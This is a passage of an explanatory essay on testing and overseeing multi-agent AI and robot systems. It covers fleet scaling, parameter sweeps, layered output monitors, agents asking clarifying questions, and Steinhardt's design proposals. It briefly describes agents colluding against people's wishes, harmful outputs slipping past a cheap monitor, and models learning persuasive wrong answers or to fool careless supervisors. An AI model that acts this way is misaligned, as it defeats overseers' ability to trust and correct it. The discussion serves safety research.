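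*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, applies this point to AI systems in general. It distinguishes miscoordination, in which agents with compatible goals get in each other's way, from conflict between agents with different goals, and from collusion, in which agents cooperate when people don't want them to. The distinction helps designers choose tests. A doorway jam is miscoordination, so a tester can look for it by checking whether every agent arrives. Collusion may pass the same test, because all the agents get what they were aiming for.

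A basic way to test a group is a parameter sweep, which runs the simulation with many combinations of settings. A designer of delivery robots might try five densities, five response times and four layouts, or 100 combinations. To be fairly sure of seeing a jam that happens once in 10,000 runs, the designer needs 30,000 runs of each combination, or three million in total. At a minute per run, that would take one computer almost six years, or 1,000 computers about two days. The sweep is worth the computing time because group behaviour often changes at a threshold, so a test at one setting can miss what happens on the other side. For example, pedestrian lanes break up when people's walking directions vary by more than a certain amount.

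The mixture of agents also affects how well a rule works. A robot that makes half of each avoidance manoeuvre may work well with copies of itself but badly with robots that never give way. Waymo's cars had trouble with copies of themselves, since the chain of honking outside the San Francisco car park required several Waymos in a row. Testers therefore need to vary the share of each type of agent from none to all.

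*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) describes road tests of an automated car in which the experimenters control the behaviour of the other road users, for instance by changing the angle and position of a stopped vehicle that blocks part of the lane. Such tests show how one car responds to a range of other road users, but not what happens when many of the vehicles around it run the same software.

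Simulating the whole population can help, but only if the simulated road users behave like real ones. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue in their 2017 paper that checking this is as hard as checking the car. They point out that a simulator may predict accidents accurately for one driving program and still be wrong about the next, because the new program might behave oddly and confuse human drivers in a way the simulator doesn't model. The same problem arises when a fleet grows, since people may drive differently once every tenth car is a robotaxi.

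Engineers also have to decide what the simulation should get right. *A simulation platform calibration method for automated vehicle evaluation* (2025) describes adjusting a simulator to match both individual vehicles and the traffic as a whole. The method reduced errors in traffic density by 4.2 per cent and in the way traffic changes over time by 3.4 per cent. It was slightly less accurate than other methods on volume and average speed, which its designers had deliberately left out. They prioritised density because it affects how often cars cut in or change lanes near the car under test, though someone studying citywide congestion might have chosen differently.

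It is difficult to show that a self-driving car is safe through road testing alone. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that it would take about 30 billion miles of driving to show that a car's decisions cause no more than one death per billion hours. Those miles would have to be driven again after any change to the planning software.

No test before release can cover everything, so companies can release a system in stages. The size of each step matters because the number of possible encounters grows faster than the fleet. A fleet of 100 cars contains 4,950 possible pairs and a fleet of 800 contains 319,600, so eight times as many cars make about 65 times as many pairs. A problem that occurs only when two cars from the same fleet meet might be too rare to notice in the small fleet but occur every day in the large one. Success at an early stage, such as Waymo had with its requests for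 confirmation at dark traffic lights, is therefore weak evidence about a much larger stage.

Monitoring has to include measures of the whole group. During San Francisco's power cut, for example, the useful warning sign was the total number of requests compared with the number that Waymo's staff could answer, not the behaviour of any one car. For AI systems that produce many outputs, *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) suggests layers of oversight, in which a monitor that uses few resources examines every output and passes suspicious ones to monitors that use more. If the first monitor flags 2 per cent of 10,000 outputs, people have only 200 to inspect, but they never see the harmful outputs that this monitor misses.

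### Letting the system ask

Proofs and tests can show whether an agent does what its designer specified, but they can't supply a target that the designer left out. An agent can sometimes infer the target by watching people. In inverse reinforcement learning, for example, it works out a reward from observed behaviour. But the same behaviour fits many goals. A driver who stops before a crossing may be letting a pedestrian go first, checking a map or waiting for a friend. An observer needs other evidence to tell which, and asking the driver is a more direct way to find out.

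A robot should ask a question when guessing would waste more time on average than asking. Suppose someone tells an office robot to take a parcel to Sam, and two people have that name. A wrong delivery wastes 20 minutes, and a question takes one minute of someone's time. If the robot's best guess has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, guessing wastes six minutes on average, so the robot should ask. If the chance is 3 per cent, guessing wastes only 0.6 minutes on average, so the robot should go ahead. A robot that underestimates its chance of being wrong will ask too seldom, even if it does the calculation correctly.

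Studies from 2025 suggest that language models were poor at recognising when they needed to ask for more information. Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave coding agents software problems from which they had removed important details. The agents struggled to tell these problems from complete ones, but when they did ask a simulated user questions, they got useful information and solved more of the problems.

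Choosing the right question is a separate skill. Belinda Li, Been Kim and Zi Wang tested it with QuestBench, which gives models reasoning problems that each lack one piece of information and has them pick the question that would supply it. The best models did well on school mathematics but chose correctly only 40 to 50 per cent of the time on logic and planning problems. They sometimes chose the wrong question even when they could solve the complete problem. The models chose from a list, so the test didn't measure whether they would ask a good question unprompted.

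Philippe Laban and colleagues found that models scored 39 per cent lower on average when a user revealed the requirements of a task over several messages instead of all at once. The models tended to guess the missing requirements, propose a complete solution too early and then stick to it. All three studies used models that developers have since replaced, so the scores are little evidence of how current ones perform. The missing details in the tasks also had definite answers, whereas a person who wants a robot to "keep the place safe" may not have worked out what that means.

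How developers train models may be part of the reason models are reluctant to ask clarifying questions. Michael Zhang, Bradley Knox and Eunsol Choi suggested in 2024 that people who rate single replies tend to prefer an immediate answer over a clarifying question. They had raters judge replies by how the conversation would turn out, and models trained on these ratings became better at asking when a request had several meanings. This is encouraging because it means the reluctance isn't a fixed property of the models.

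Asking also uses up people's limited attention. One model in Szeider's experiment messaged its operator about eight times a run, and 10,000 such agents would send about 80,000 messages in the same period. Systems that rely on questions need enough people to answer them, as Waymo's backlog showed. They also need a safe way to wait for answers, so a car must not stop in the middle of a junction.

A person's answer can also be wrong or out of date. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of letting a person change the robot's objective has the same weakness. Asking questions moves part of the problem from the robot to the person, who may be better placed to solve it but may still fail.

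### Steinhardt's proposals

Steinhardt drew several design principles from comparing neural networks with ecosystems, markets and other complex adaptive systems. The principles are reasonable, but most of his support for them comes from those other systems. Experiments on AI and robots directly support only a few parts of them.

He suggests training models to have limited aims by giving them many different goals and teaching them to stop pursuing each one at a certain point, in the hope that they will learn to stop in general. He compares this to financial rules that limit how much risk a bank may take. The set-point experiments described earlier gave instructions to models that were already trained, so they show that instructions may not be enough, but not whether training would work better. Even if a model learned to stop collecting apples at four and paperclips at 100, it might not do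 the same with money or computing power.

Sheth and colleagues propose comparable limits for systems that search for novelty. One caps the complexity of outputs so that people can still evaluate them. Another keeps the search within a fixed distance of behaviour already known to be safe. Both resemble the filter in front of the wall, but nobody knows how to measure a scientific idea's distance from safety as one would measure the distance to a wall. Sheth and colleagues suggest that a language model could act as the judge, which would make the limit only as reliable as that model. These proposals are research directions, not tested designs.

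There is somewhat more evidence for diversity among systems. Steinhardt argues that copies of one model are likely to fail in the same way, while different models might detect and stop each other's failures. Differences can also help a group complete a task. A detour ended the doorway jam, and two types of robot built the single heap in Song and colleagues' work. But in both cases, a designer chose the difference to fit the task.

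Differences between agents can also do harm. Pedestrian lanes break up when people's directions vary too much, and there would be more crashes if some drivers in a country kept left and others kept right. Differences help agents that are competing for the same doorway, but agents that depend on a convention need to follow the same one. Steinhardt himself warns that AI systems with different goals might compete, and that competition could favour worse goals across the population. None of the experiments tests whether one advanced AI model would reliably stop another.

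The principle that a large safe system usually grows from a small safe one comes from John Gall's 1975 book on how systems fail. Steinhardt concludes that developers should keep a model safe throughout training instead of correcting it at the end. Early in training, he would teach models to accept being shut down, and he would postpone teaching them to use tools. In a 2023 experiment relevant to part of this proposal, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues used human preferences during a language model's initial training on text. The model produced offensive text much less often than models they corrected only afterwards. The models were small by current standards, and avoiding offensive text is a much narrower aim than accepting shutdown.

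Starting with a safe system also doesn't guarantee that it will stay safe as it grows. A small fleet may work well because its cars rarely meet, and engineers can't use Steinhardt's principle to work out how many cars they can add before that changes. The principle is most useful together with staged release, which gives people a chance to see new problems while they are still small.

A related proposal is to supervise models well from the start of training. Doctors try to give enough antibiotic to kill all the bacteria, because a weak dose lets the hardiest survive and evolve. Steinhardt argues that, similarly, a model first trained under careless supervisors could learn to fool them and then gradually get better at it as supervision gets stricter. If supervision is good from the start, small deceptions bring no reward and the model may never learn larger ones. Models rewarded by human judges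 have learned to give persuasive wrong answers, which supports his account of the danger but doesn't show that strict supervision from the start would prevent deception. Careful supervision is also expensive when a model produces millions of answers.

Steinhardt's most drastic suggestion is not to build certain systems, or to build them only with a strong justification and safeguards. He points to synthetic biology, where researchers accept that some self-replicating organisms are too dangerous to make. No experiment can measure the harm an unbuilt system would have done, so the decision has to rest on judgement about similar systems and what people would lose without it. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that too much caution could hold back useful work on systems that are still too weak to do much damage. This argument for waiting to restrict them is weaker if the danger would become apparent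 only after release, when copies are already running in many places.
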